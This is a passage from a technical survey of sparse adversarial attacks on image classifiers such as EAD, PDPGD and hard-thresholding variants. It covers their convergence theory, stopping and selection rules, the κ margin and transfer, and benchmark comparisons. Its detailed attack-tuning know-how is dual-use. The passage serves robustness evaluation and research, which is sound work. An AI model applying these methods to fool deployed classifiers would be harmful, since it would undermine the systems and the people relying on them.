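| Exponential decay | no | yes |

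The second schedule, which the StrAttack code uses, only just fails. It is probably good enough in practice, since a white-box attack computes its gradient without random noise. Exponential decay, as in PDPGD, fails more seriously. Even if PDPGD's schedule continued forever, its steps would add up to only about 109 times the first one, so the search could stall before reaching a stationary point. The more likely reading of EAD's schedule, 0.01√(1 − k/K), reaches zero after K iterations, so a theorem about infinitely many steps does not apply to it.

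Because EAD's threshold is fixed, its effective penalty β/αₖ grows without limit as the step size αₖ falls. Under the second schedule and without momentum, EAD would therefore converge to the original image if it ran forever. It avoids this by stopping after 1,000 iterations and keeping the best successful adversarial example found.

Davis and colleagues give no rate for tame functions in general, but they quote one for a smaller class, the weakly convex functions. A function is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of the squared Euclidean length makes it convex. This allows kinks that point down, like that of |x|, but not kinks that point up, like that of −|x|. For the plain subgradient method on these functions, a measure of distance from stationarity falls as k^(−1/4), where k is the number of iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many iterations.

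A targeted hinge loss on a network with smooth units belongs to this class because it is a maximum of smooth functions. An untargeted one generally does not, because its margin is a minimum of smooth functions and so has kinks that point up. Rectified linear units can also create such kinks, as in Davis and colleagues' example (1 − max{x, 0})², which is flat to the left of zero and has slope −2 just to the right.

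"Stationary" has a weaker meaning than usual at a kink. The slope there is a set containing the limits of nearby gradients and all their averages, and the point is stationary if any member of that set balances the penalty. In the earlier four-pixel example, with effects of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the solution changes pixel 1 by 0.245 and leaves the others alone. This puts the image exactly on the decision boundary, where the hinge's gradient can be anything between zero and its full value. At 0.375 of the full value, the slopes are 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.19, so the point is stationary because the slope for pixel 1 equals λ and the others are smaller. The top of −|x| is also stationary under this definition, even though it is a maximum, because the slopes −1 and 1 average to zero.

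### The rates that the attack papers quote

Chen and colleagues write that FISTA gives EAD "the optimal convergence rate for first-order optimization methods", citing Beck and Teboulle. Beck and Teboulle's 1/k² theorem does not apply to EAD, because EAD's loss is not convex, its hinge has no Lipschitz gradient, and its threshold does not scale with the step size. Chen and colleagues' proof of optimality covers only a single shrink-and-clip step, so it does not show where repeated steps lead.

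Matyasko and Chau motivate the proximal version of their attack by comparing the 1/T convergence rate of proximal gradient descent with the 1/√T rate of subgradient descent, where T is the number of iterations. Both rates are proved for a fixed, convex objective. PDPGD changes its penalty weight at every iteration, so its objective changes too, and it uses Proximal Adam, to which the 1/T proof does not apply.

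Matyasko and Chau acknowledge that the game in their attack is not zero-sum, because the two players optimise different functions. They point out that such games still have a weaker kind of equilibrium. However, the usual argument that gradient descent reaches this equilibrium also requires convex losses, so it does not show that the perturbation converges.

The convex rates may still describe part of a run, because a targeted hinge loss is a maximum of linear functions, and therefore convex, while the image stays within one linear piece of the network. This could help explain why shrinkage and momentum work well in practice. However, the argument holds only within one piece, and the number of pieces a search crosses on its way to the boundary is not known in advance.

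### Gradients estimated from queries

An attacker who can only query a network has to estimate the gradient from its outputs. *Faster Gradient-Free Proximal Stochastic Methods for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) analyses proximal steps with two such estimates. The coordinate estimate nudges each input value slightly up and down and divides the change in the loss by the distance between the two points, which takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. The Gaussian estimate makes one nudge in a random direction and needs only two queries.

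Their loss is an average of n smooth, possibly non-convex terms, and the penalty is convex, like the ℓ1 norm. They assume Lipschitz gradients whose squared length is at most σ². With d input values and T iterations, the average squared gradient mapping falls as d/T for the coordinate estimate. An earlier method by Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang achieved only √(d/T).

For the Gaussian estimate, the bound is d/T + dσ², and the second term does not shrink as T grows. A smaller nudge reduces the coordinate estimate's error, but part of the Gaussian estimate's error comes from the random direction and remains however small the nudge is. The squared gradient is assumed to be at most σ², so a bound with a remaining error of order dσ² guarantees very little for an image with thousands of values.

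The improvement comes from variance reduction. The method occasionally computes an estimate over all n terms and uses it to correct quicker estimates from a few terms. In experiments that included adversarial examples, Huang and colleagues found that their methods converged faster than the earlier one. The correction is useful when one perturbation has to work on many images. For a single image, n is 1, so with the coordinate estimate the method reduces to ordinary soft thresholding with an estimated gradient.

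Assuming a Lipschitz gradient is no more realistic here than in the white-box case. *Faster Gradient-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2023) treats the loss as non-smooth and tests its method in untargeted attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Those attacks limit the largest change to 0.2 instead of penalising the ℓ1 size, and enforce the limit with a projection that the paper calls heuristic. Research on query-based proximal steps has continued, for example in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025).

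### When the support settles

The iteration can identify exactly which pixels to change long before the sizes of the changes are accurate. The condition is that, at the solution δ*, the slope for every unchanged value is strictly smaller than λ in magnitude, whereas stationarity alone would also allow equality. The gap is λ minus the largest of these magnitudes.

Nutini and colleagues give a short proof for α = 1/L. Suppose that the perturbation is within gap/(2L) of the solution:

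1. An unchanged value of the solution can currently be no further from zero than gap/(2L).
2. Its slope differs from the slope at the solution by at most gap/2, so it is at most λ − gap/2.
3. The gradient step therefore moves it to at most gap/(2L) + (λ − gap/2)/L = λ/L from zero.
4. This is exactly the threshold, so shrinkage sets the value to zero.

The same happens in every later iteration if the perturbation stays that close. It does when g is strongly convex, and the unwanted values then stay at zero after at most (L/μ) · log(2LD/gap) iterations. With L = 100, μ = 2, D = 0.4 and a gap of 0.01, that is about 450 iterations. A gap a hundred times smaller adds only 230. A similar bound applies to the values that should change, which stay nonzero once the remaining distance is below the smallest of their changes.

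Strong convexity is needed only to count the iterations before the support stops changing. Hare and Lewis had earlier shown for a much wider class of problems, including non-convex ones, that the support stops changing after finitely many steps if the iterates converge to a point with a strict gap. For a smooth network, their result and that of Attouch and colleagues together imply that the support eventually stops changing, but they don't give the number of iterations this takes.

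The one-variable loss ½(δ − 0.3)² shows how much the gap matters. Its slope at zero has size 0.3. Starting from 0.3 with a step size of 0.1:

| λ | Gap | Iterations until δ is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | never |

In the last row, each iteration multiplies δ by 0.9, so the value approaches zero without reaching it.

Once the support is fixed, an attack could stop thresholding and adjust only the pixels that have changed, which is a much smaller problem. Nutini and colleagues suggest switching to a faster solver, such as Newton's method, at that point. However, an attacker cannot tell in advance when this is safe, because the gap depends on the slopes at the solution, which is still unknown. The slopes at the current image give an estimate, but its error can be up to L times the unknown remaining distance to the solution. A support that has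 stayed the same for 50 iterations may therefore still change. Adjusting λ or c during the run also changes the solution and the gap.

With a hinge loss, the support may never settle, even if a gap exists. At the four-pixel solution, pixel 2 can have a slope of 0.75, below λ = 1.5, but the iteration only uses a slope of 2 before the label flips and zero afterwards. Pixel 2 therefore becomes nonzero at iterations 17 and 20 and returns to zero one iteration later each time. Smaller steps make these changes to pixel 2 smaller but cannot prevent them, because a slope of 2 exceeds λ at any step size. The logistic loss avoids this problem because its gradient varies smoothly around the stationary point, where pixel 1 changes by 0.373 and the label flips. The gap of 0.75 then keeps the other three pixels at zero.

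### What a stationary point leaves open

A stationary point need not flip the label. For example, the original image is stationary when λ is at or above the critical weight, or for any λ if the network's scores are flat around the image.

A stationary point also does not have to be the smallest successful perturbation. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and raising pixel A lowers it by 4 per unit. Raising pixel B lowers it by only 1 per unit for the first 0.05 but by 19 per unit after that, so raising B by 0.1 would bring the margin to zero. With λ = 1.5 and c = 1, however, B's initial slope is too small for it to leave zero, so the search raises A by 0.25 instead. No small adjustment improves that result. PDPGD uses random starting perturbations, which give the search a chance of getting B past the first 0.05.

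Stationarity constrains the number of changed pixels least when the attack penalises that number directly. In *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, Kanzow and Weiß (2025) call a point stationary if its nonzero values cannot be improved while its zeros, here the unchanged pixels, stay fixed. Minimising the attack loss over any chosen set of pixels therefore gives a stationary point. The original image is always stationary because it has no changed pixels to adjust.

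Kanzow and Weiß replace the count of changed pixels with a continuous formulation. They give each change δᵢ an auxiliary variable yᵢ ≥ 0 and require δᵢyᵢ = 0. A suitable function of yᵢ then adds nothing to the objective for an unchanged pixel and a fixed amount ρ for a changed one. They next replace the constraint δᵢyᵢ = 0 with a penalty on the sum of |δᵢ|yᵢ, which amounts to an ℓ1 penalty with an adjustable weight for each pixel. They prove that with a large enough finite weight on this sum, every stationary point of the constrained problem is also stationary for the penalised one. The converse holds locally under a regularity condition.

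Their experiment shows how much the results of such searches can differ. They attacked 100 MNIST images on a network with sigmoid units and average pooling. This network has no kinks, so the smooth theory applies. Three solvers worked on the same ℓ0 problem, each lowering ρ until the label changed. On average, the penalty method changed about 11 pixels with a projected gradient solver and about 29 with a proximal one, while direct hard thresholding changed about 17. The solvers also stopped after 1,000 iterations or when progress stalled, so some runs may have ended before reaching a stationary point, and the final ρ could differ between runs.

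## When should the search stop?

The convergence results are little help in deciding when to end a run, because they describe the limit of infinitely many iterations. With a hinge loss, the search may never converge. An attacker has to choose both when to stop and which of the images found during the search to return.

### Four rules that are easy to confuse

Papers and attack code use "early stopping" loosely, and the phrase can refer to at least four rules:

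1. First success: the run ends at the first image with the wanted label.
2. Stall check: the run ends when the objective has stopped falling, whether or not the label has flipped.
3. Best success: the run completes a fixed number of iterations, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has seen.
4. Fewer runs: the attack cuts short the outer search over the loss weight c.

An attack can combine them. The torchattacks version of EAD checks for a stall within each run and returns the best successful adversarial example from all nine runs.

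The option names are also confusing. In torchattacks and in Araujo's version of EAD, `abort_early` turns on the stall check. Foolbox, another attack library, has an option with the same name, but its documentation in *Decision-based attacks* says the option stops an attack that shifts and rotates images as soon as the attack succeeds. In Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the first-success option is called `return_early`.

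Matyasko and Chau ran EAD with "no early stopping" when they compared it with their own attack, PDPGD. They probably meant the stall check, because they also set EAD to return the successful example with the smallest ℓ1 perturbation, which makes little sense if each run ends at its first success. Turning the check off made EAD more thorough but slower, so this setting probably accounts for some of PDPGD's twelvefold speed advantage on CIFAR-10.

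Stopping at the first success shortens runs on easy images but saves no time on a run that never succeeds. The stall check mostly shortens runs that have no chance of succeeding, such as EAD's early ones, in which c is too small for any pixel to move.

Whether a run can stop at its first success depends on its purpose. Foolbox's `return_early` belongs to an attack with a budget ε, which an outer search adjusts in 20 steps by default. Each run only tests whether the attack can succeed within ε, so one success is enough. In a penalised attack, the run itself has to make the perturbation small, and at the first success the perturbation may still be much larger than necessary.

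### What happens at the decision boundary

With κ = 0, the hinge loss acts only until the label flips, and shrinkage then pulls the perturbation back across the boundary. The four-pixel example, with α = 0.01 and λ = 1.5, first flips the label at iteration 9. It then continues as follows, with pixels 3 and 4 unchanged throughout:

| Iteration | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Margin | Target label | ℓ1 size |
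|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.225 | 0.045 | −0.01 | yes | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.210 | 0.030 | 0.08 | no | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.235 | 0.035 | −0.03 | yes | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.06 | no | 0.24 |
| 13 | 0.245 | 0.025 | −0.05 | yes | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.230 | 0.010 | 0.04 | no | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.255 | 0.015 | −0.07 | yes | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.02 | no | 0.24 |
| 17 | 0.265 | 0.005 | −0.09 | yes | 0.27 |
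| 18 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.02 | yes | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0.235 | 0 | 0.04 | no | 0.235 |

Each cycle of two iterations adds 0.01 to pixel 1 and takes 0.01 from pixel 2. The ℓ1 size stays the same, but pixel 1 is twice as effective, so the margin falls by 0.02 from one success to the next. By iteration 17 it is −0.09. The next shrinkage raises it by only 0.07, so the image keeps its adversarial label at iteration 18 even though pixel 2 has returned to zero and only pixel 1 is still changed.

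The first successful image is therefore not the sparsest, and the last image may not be successful. An attacker who stopped between iterations 9 and 20 and returned the current image would fail at five of these twelve iterations.

Smaller steps do not improve the first adversarial example the search finds. With α = 0.001, the label flips at iteration 90 with the same changes of 0.225 and 0.045, because both pixels have grown in the same proportion as before. The search still has to continue after the flip to remove pixel 2.

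With a different loss, the first success can be the best one. If we use the logistic loss instead of the hinge in this example, pixel 2 never moves, because the loss's slope with respect to it stays just below λ. The change in pixel 1 flips the label at iteration 27, when it is 0.2455, which is almost optimal. The change then keeps growing towards 0.373, so an attacker who returned the last image would get a perturbation about 50% larger than necessary.

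*PGD-Imp* (2024), a variant of projected gradient descent that aims for invisible changes, stops at the first success for this reason. It compares continuing past the decision boundary to overfitting a network in training. The comparison fits attacks whose loss keeps moving the image further past the boundary after the label has flipped. With a hinge loss and soft thresholding, iterations after the first success can instead remove pixels from the perturbation.

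Keeping the best successful perturbation works in both cases but requires completing the run. EAD and PDPGD both do this. PDPGD's pseudocode starts the stored perturbation at zero and replaces it only with one that is no larger, so an implementation that follows it literally would never store a success. The stored size has to start at infinity, as it does in the attack by Pintor and colleagues.

That attack is designed to cross the boundary back and forth. It uses a budget ε instead of a penalty. After its first success, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ whenever the current image succeeds and by 1 + γ whenever it fails, while γ shrinks along a cosine curve to 0.0001. Pintor and colleagues describe this as walking along the boundary towards a local optimum, much as the four-pixel search shifts the change from pixel 2 to pixel 1. They add that this requires enough iterations and a small enough final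 step.

Many published implementations nevertheless return the last image, as Cinà and colleagues point out in *AttackBench*. Their benchmark instead records the best successful image that each attack finds, even if the attack's own code would have discarded it. Someone who runs the same code directly may therefore get worse results than the benchmark reports.

Rounding can also undo a success close to the decision boundary. Image files usually store each value as a whole number of 255ths, so saving an image rounds every change. Rounding the changes at iteration 9 gives 57/255 and 11/255, which moves the margin from −0.01 to −0.0004. A slightly less favourable rounding would have undone the misclassification. *PGD-Imp* starts testing for success only in its later iterations, when the accumulated perturbation is large enough to survive rounding. An attack that keeps its best successful example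 could round each candidate before testing it, which needs no extra forward pass.

### Which success to keep

"Best" needs a definition, since the smallest perturbation by one measure may not be the smallest by another. Chen and colleagues consider two selection rules for EAD. The elastic-net rule keeps the success with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the ℓ1 rule keeps the one with the lowest ℓ1 size. These are the average sizes at β = 0.001 for randomly chosen targets, and both rules succeed on every image:

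| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, elastic-net rule | 17.4 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, elastic-net rule | 8.18 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 rule | 6.13 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, elastic-net rule | 69.5 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 rule | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On MNIST, the ℓ1 rule reduces the ℓ1 size by 19%, but the Euclidean length rises by 10% and the largest single change by 29%. On ImageNet, the ℓ1 size falls by 41% and the Euclidean length rises by only 2%. The rule does not affect the search, so it requires no extra computation. On MNIST, it reduces the ℓ1 size more than a fivefold increase in β does, since the elastic-net rule at β = 0.005 still gives an ℓ1 size of 14.49.

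The difference is this large because β is so small that the elastic-net rule hardly takes the ℓ1 size into account. For a typical MNIST result, the ℓ1 term adds about 0.017 to the score and the squared Euclidean length adds about 4, so the rule in effect picks the successful perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length. EAD's search applies an effective ℓ1 weight of at least 100β, so the attack searches for sparse perturbations and then mostly ignores sparsity when choosing among them.

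The four-pixel example shows the same thing. Iteration 9 changes two pixels with a perturbation of squared length 0.053, and iteration 18 changes one pixel with a perturbation of squared length 0.063. With β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule selects iteration 9. It would select iteration 18 only if β were above about 0.49. The ℓ1 rule selects iteration 18 for any β.

Libraries differ in which rule they offer. Araujo's version lets the user choose either rule, and torchattacks always applies the elastic-net rule. Foolbox lists its EAD attack under the elastic-net rule, although Matyasko and Chau ran it with the ℓ1 rule. Two published ℓ1 sizes for EAD may therefore differ only because they were obtained with different selection rules. An evaluator who cares about the number of changed pixels could also keep the successful example that changes the fewest pixels. This would again take almost no extra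 computation, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

### Stall checks can misfire

The stall check in torchattacks ends the run unless the objective has fallen by at least a millionth since the previous check. This works if the objective falls steadily, but near the boundary it goes up and down.

In the four-pixel example, the objective is the hinge loss plus 1.5 times the ℓ1 size. It falls to 0.405 at iteration 9, rises to 0.44 at iteration 10 and returns to exactly 0.405 at iteration 11. Checking after every iteration would end the run at iteration 10, because the objective has risen. Checking after every second iteration, starting with the first, would end it at iteration 11, because the objective is the same as at iteration 9. Either way, the attacker would be left with the two-pixel perturbation. At iterations 1, 11 and 21, the objective is 0.915, 0.405 and 0.3675, so checking only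 at those iterations would let the search continue past iteration 18.

The interval between checks should therefore cover several crossings of the boundary. In torchattacks, it is a tenth of the planned run, or ten iterations with the default settings, so shortening the run makes the check more likely to end the search too soon. The search could instead stop after a set number of iterations without improvement in the best success, but that limit must also be long enough. In the example, every success from iteration 9 to 17 has an ℓ1 size of 0.27, so a limit of eight iterations would end the search one iteration too soon.

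Two details of the torchattacks code make the check less reliable. The check uses the batch's total objective, so a few images whose objectives are rising can end the run for others that are still improving. The result for one image can therefore depend on which other images share its batch. The code also checks for a stall before it tests for success, so it never tests the images from the iteration in which it stops.

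Because the step size decays, EAD's effective penalty is strongest at the end of the run, so a search that stops early also misses the phase that would have removed the smallest changes. The first-success rule has the same drawback.

### Going past the boundary

With κ above zero, the search moves back and forth around a margin of −κ instead of zero. In the four-pixel example, one shrinkage raises the margin by at most 0.09, so with κ = 0.1 the label can't flip back. Every image from iteration 9 onwards has the target label, so the attacker could safely return the last one. However, the perturbation is larger, because reaching a margin of −0.1 requires changing pixel 1 by at least 0.27, compared with 0.245 to reach the boundary.

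A larger κ can also make the perturbation less sparse. Pixel 1 starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5, which gives a lead of 1.02, so for κ = 1.5 pixel 2 must also change by 0.24. Pintor and colleagues note that the Carlini–Wagner attack needs κ = 0 to find the smallest perturbation, and the same holds for EAD.

The test for success must also require a lead of κ. Otherwise the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that flips the label, which usually gives an image near the boundary whatever the value of κ. The test in torchattacks subtracts κ from the target's score before finding the highest score, which is correct for a single image. For a batch, the code subtracts κ from the score of every label that is a target anywhere in the batch. If the batch contains all ten targets, all ten scores fall by κ and the test no longer requires any lead.

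The main reason to set κ above zero is transfer to a second network. That network's boundary lies elsewhere, so an image that barely crosses the first boundary often fails to cross the second. Chen and colleagues attacked an undefended MNIST network and tried the results on a network trained with defensive distillation. The success rates for randomly chosen targets, with EAD using the elastic-net rule, were:

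| κ | EAD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| 30 | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 95.2% | 87.4% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 80.6% |
| 60 | 90.0% | 67.9% |

The perturbations that transfer are large. At κ = 50, EAD's perturbations have an average ℓ1 size of 66, nearly four times the 17.4 of its ordinary MNIST attack. Their largest change to a single pixel averages 0.98, almost the pixel's full range.

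Chen and colleagues conclude that ℓ1-based examples transfer better, and credit the shrinkage step. The table shows better transfer only for large κ. Up to κ = 30, EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack are about level, with the Carlini–Wagner attack ahead at 20. The gap opens where the Carlini–Wagner attack begins to fail, especially on difficult targets. For the hardest of the nine wrong labels, its success rate at κ = 50 is 0.5%, against 87% for EAD. Chen and colleagues suggest that for large κ the optimiser may not find an image with the required lead. EAD's advantage may therefore come less from sparsity than from its ability to reach a large lead. The change of variables in the Carlini–Wagner attack could partly explain this, because its gradient vanishes as a pixel approaches 0 or 1, where such large perturbations have to push it.

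As an attack on distillation, the result is now mostly history, since EAD, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, also breaks distilled networks directly.

### Speed against reliability

*AttackBench* gives an idea of how much computation early stopping saves. Cinà and colleagues limit every attack to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Of the leading ℓ0 attacks, VFGA used the least computation, which they attribute to its early stopping. On CIFAR-10 it averaged only 18 backward passes and succeeded on 94.4% of the images. On ImageNet it averaged 44, but its success rate fell to 63.6%, and they conclude that it becomes less reliable on larger images.

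Counting only backward passes understates VFGA's computation, because it also makes 388 forward passes per image on CIFAR-10. Its total of 406 passes is about a fifth of the total for σ-zero, the highest-ranked ℓ0 attack, which succeeds on every image in both datasets.

Early stopping may not have caused the failures either, because a rule that ends the search at the first success never interrupts a search that has yet to succeed. The limit of 2,000 passes is a more likely cause. VFGA averaged 972 passes per image on ImageNet. If it used all 2,000 passes on each of the 36% of images where it failed, it would have needed about 380 on each of the others, much as on CIFAR-10. This would mean that VFGA is quick on images where a few steps can fool the classifier, but too slow to succeed on the rest within the limit.

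The first-success rule can leave the perturbation larger than necessary. DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack, stops as soon as the label flips. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's version succeeded on every image with 80 backward passes, but it scored only 67 out of 100 for optimality, a measure of how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations that any tested attack found. DDN, an ℓ2 attack that keeps adjusting its budget around the boundary, took 1,000 backward passes and scored 98. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap.

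The benchmark also includes two implementations of EAD that spent their passes very differently, one from Foolbox and one from ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Each used its own default settings in untargeted attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Foolbox: backward passes | Foolbox: success | Foolbox: optimality | ART: backward passes | ART: success | ART: optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
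| Undefended | 207 | 100% | 82 | 1,665 | 100% | 73 |
| Certified defence | 182 | 100% | 61 | 1,665 | 79% | 41 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 199 | 100% | 48 | 1,665 | 100% | 57 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 150 | 100% | 83 | 1,665 | 47% | 38 |
| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 245 | 100% | 86 | 1,665 | 100% | 58 |

Foolbox's version stopped after at most 727 of the 2,000 allowed passes, probably because of a stall check, while ART's version used all 2,000 on every network. Foolbox's version still did better on four of the five networks. A likely explanation is that ending unproductive runs early leaves passes for other values of c, while ART's version reached the limit before finishing its search. But the two versions may differ in many ways besides stopping, so the comparison is only suggestive.

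The effect of cutting an outer search short is clearer in Croce and Hein's adaptive ℓ1 attack. ART's version starts each run from five random points, while the original starts from one. According to Cinà and colleagues, the extra starts used up the limit before the outer search could try smaller budgets. The attack's optimality on CIFAR-10 fell from 91 to 26.

Deliberately doing fewer runs carries the same risk. In the earlier example of the search over c, EAD's last three runs all fail. Skipping them would have saved a third of the work, but nobody could have known in advance that they would fail. IBM's instructions suggest a single run with a large c, which saves more work but gives up the refinement entirely. If a user asks torchattacks for ten or more runs, the last one repeats the lowest c that has worked, as a small safeguard.

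Any of these shortcuts can make a network look more robust than it is, because a search that stops too soon finds a larger perturbation or none. The safer choice for measuring robustness is to run a fixed number of iterations with κ = 0 and keep the best successful example by the measure that the evaluator intends to report. A stall check is a reasonable way to save computation if its interval is long and each image is checked separately. Stopping at the first success is enough for a quick screening, or when an outer search over budgets refines the result.

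This advice rests on how the rules work and on comparisons between attacks that differ in several respects. No published ablation appears to change only the stopping rule of an ISTA-type attack. Such an experiment would take little compute, because a single full-length run already includes the first success, the best success by each measure, the point where a stall check would have stopped, and the last image. Recording all of these for a few hundred images would show how much sparsity each rule loses.

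## Do other thresholding rules change fewer pixels?

Rules that leave large changes alone, or that keep or drop whole pixels, can flip a label with fewer pixels, because soft thresholding shrinks every change, including the large ones that contribute most to flipping the label. The other rules are harder to control, and the published attacks that use them differ from EAD in so many other ways that it is hard to tell how much the rule itself contributes.

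### What shrinkage costs

Soft thresholding subtracts αλ from the size of each pixel's change in every iteration, however large the change is. The change therefore stops growing once its effect on the loss has fallen to λ per unit, even if increasing it slightly would flip the label. The rest of the change needed to flip the label then has to come from other pixels.

Suppose the margin starts at 0.84. Raising pixel 1 by δ lowers the margin by 4δ − 4δ², so each further unit has less effect. Raising pixel 2 always lowers it by 2 per unit. Raising pixel 1 alone by 0.3 reaches the boundary, but by then its slope has fallen to 1.6, below that of pixel 2. The change with the smallest ℓ1 norm raises pixel 1 by only 0.25, where the two slopes are equal, and pixel 2 by 0.045. Its ℓ1 norm is 0.295 instead of 0.3, but it changes two pixels instead of one.

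Soft thresholding does not reach the one-pixel answer for any λ. With c = 1 and λ at 2 or more, the change to pixel 1 never exceeds 0.25 and the label never flips. With λ below 2, pixel 2 leaves zero in the first iteration. For α = 0.01 and λ = 1.5, the label flips at iteration 15, when pixel 1 has changed by 0.223 and pixel 2 by 0.075.

Kanzow and Weiß describe a more extreme case from finance. If the weights in a portfolio add up to 1 and none is negative, their ℓ1 norm is always 1, whether the portfolio holds one asset or 400.

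### Hard, ℓ1/2 and group thresholding

Hard thresholding comes from penalising the number of changed values directly. Keeping a value v at full size costs αλ, and setting it to zero costs ½v² in distance from the gradient step. The cheaper option is

v if |v| > √(2αλ), and 0 otherwise.

The ℓ1/2 penalty is λ times the sum of the square roots of the absolute changes. It rises steeply near zero and flattens out, so it takes less from large changes than from small ones. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, use a known formula for its proximal operator:

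(2/3) · v · (1 + cos(2π/3 − 2φ/3)) if |v| > (3/2)(αλ)^(2/3), and 0 otherwise,

where φ = arccos((αλ/4) · (|v|/3)^(−3/2)).

Group rules treat several values as one unit, such as the three colours of a pixel or all the values in a square patch. If ‖v_G‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the changes in group G, group soft thresholding multiplies the whole group by

max(1 − αλ/‖v_G‖₂, 0).

Group hard thresholding leaves the group alone if its length exceeds √(2αλ) and otherwise sets all of it to zero.

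The next table applies each rule to the same six values, which belong to two colour pixels. The same αλ gives different cut-offs in different rules, so the weights are chosen to give the first three rules a cut-off of 0.3. The group rules have a cut-off of 0.52, which is √3 times as high because each group contains three values.

| Rule | αλ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before thresholding | | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 |
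| Soft | 0.3 | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0, 0 |
| ℓ1/2 | 0.089 | 0.54, 0, 0 | 0.32, 0, 0 |
| Hard | 0.045 | 0.60, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0, 0 |
| Group soft | 0.52 | 0.12, 0.04, 0.03 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Group hard | 0.135 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first three rules leave two changed values in two pixels, while the group rules leave three changed values in one pixel. Which result is sparser depends on whether the evaluator counts values or pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which two earlier attacks each changed 21 values on average. The attack that selects whole pixels changed 7 pixels, and the one that treats every value separately changed 15.

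Hard thresholding finds the one-pixel answer in the two-pixel example. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.032. The gradient step changes pixel 2 by 0.02, so thresholding resets that change to zero every time. Pixel 1 changes by 0.04 in the first iteration, and nothing shrinks that change afterwards. At iteration 11 the change reaches 0.3 and the label flips. The hinge loss then has zero gradient, so the image stops changing.

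### Jumps, tuning and local minima

Soft and group soft thresholding vary continuously with the input, but the output of the hard, ℓ1/2 and group hard rules can jump. With a cut-off of 0.3, hard thresholding turns 0.299 into zero and leaves 0.301 unchanged, while the ℓ1/2 rule turns 0.301 into about 0.2. A tiny difference in the gradient can therefore add or remove a large change to the image, and removing one may restore the original label. The homotopy attack by Zhu and colleagues limits such jumps by capping how many new values can become nonzero.

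The same three rules also make the penalty weight harder to choose, because the right value depends on the step size. Under hard thresholding, a value leaves zero only if its slope is larger than √(2λ/α). In the earlier four-pixel example, with slopes of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a weight of λ = 0.05 lets pixel 1 change if α is 0.01. If α is 0.005, the required slope rises to 4.5 and no pixel changes. So an attacker who reduces the step size to get a more accurate result must reduce λ too.

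Large steps are also a problem because they can overshoot the boundary, and no shrinkage corrects this. With α = 0.01, the change to pixel 1 grows by 0.04 per iteration and flips the label at the seventh iteration, when it reaches 0.28, past the boundary at 0.245. Soft thresholding took 18 iterations to find a one-pixel perturbation, but the change was smaller, at 0.25.

An ℓ0 penalty also creates many local minima. Raising an unchanged pixel slightly adds the full λ to the objective but lowers the attack loss only a little, so no small move away from zero lowers the objective. Even with a convex attack loss, the objective can therefore have a separate local minimum for every subset of pixels, which means 16 for a four-pixel image and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image. With an ℓ1 penalty and a convex loss, every local minimum is a global minimum. In the four-pixel example, changing pixel 2 alone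 by 0.49 is a local minimum of the ℓ0 objective, although pixel 1 needs only half as large a change.

A larger step size can sometimes let the iteration escape such a minimum. *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* (Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of hard thresholding that keeps the K largest values after each gradient step and sets the rest to zero. In one of its examples, only one of two values may be nonzero. At the point (0, 1), the gradient is (−4, 0), so adjusting the second value does not help. But a gradient step moves the first value to 4α. If α is above ¼, the first value becomes the larger one, so the iteration keeps it and sets the second to zero. The usual limit of 1/L on the step size still matters, because below it the iteration never has to leave the best solution.

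Fixing K removes the need to choose λ, but ties can still make the result ambiguous. For example, keeping the two largest entries of (3, 1, 1) can give either (3, 1, 0) or (3, 0, 1). Bergamaschi and colleagues used their method to find a single perturbation for the whole MNIST dataset, and the classifier's accuracy fell as they allowed the perturbation to change more pixels. In their examples of misclassified digits, it changes 25 of the 784 pixels. They did not compare the attack with one based on soft thresholding.

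All these rules also use the gradient to choose which new pixels to change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that the top of the gradient's ranking of new pixels is unreliable on robust ImageNet models. A bad ranking does more harm to a rule that admits a few pixels at full size than to one that lets many grow slowly.

### Three solvers for one ℓ0 problem

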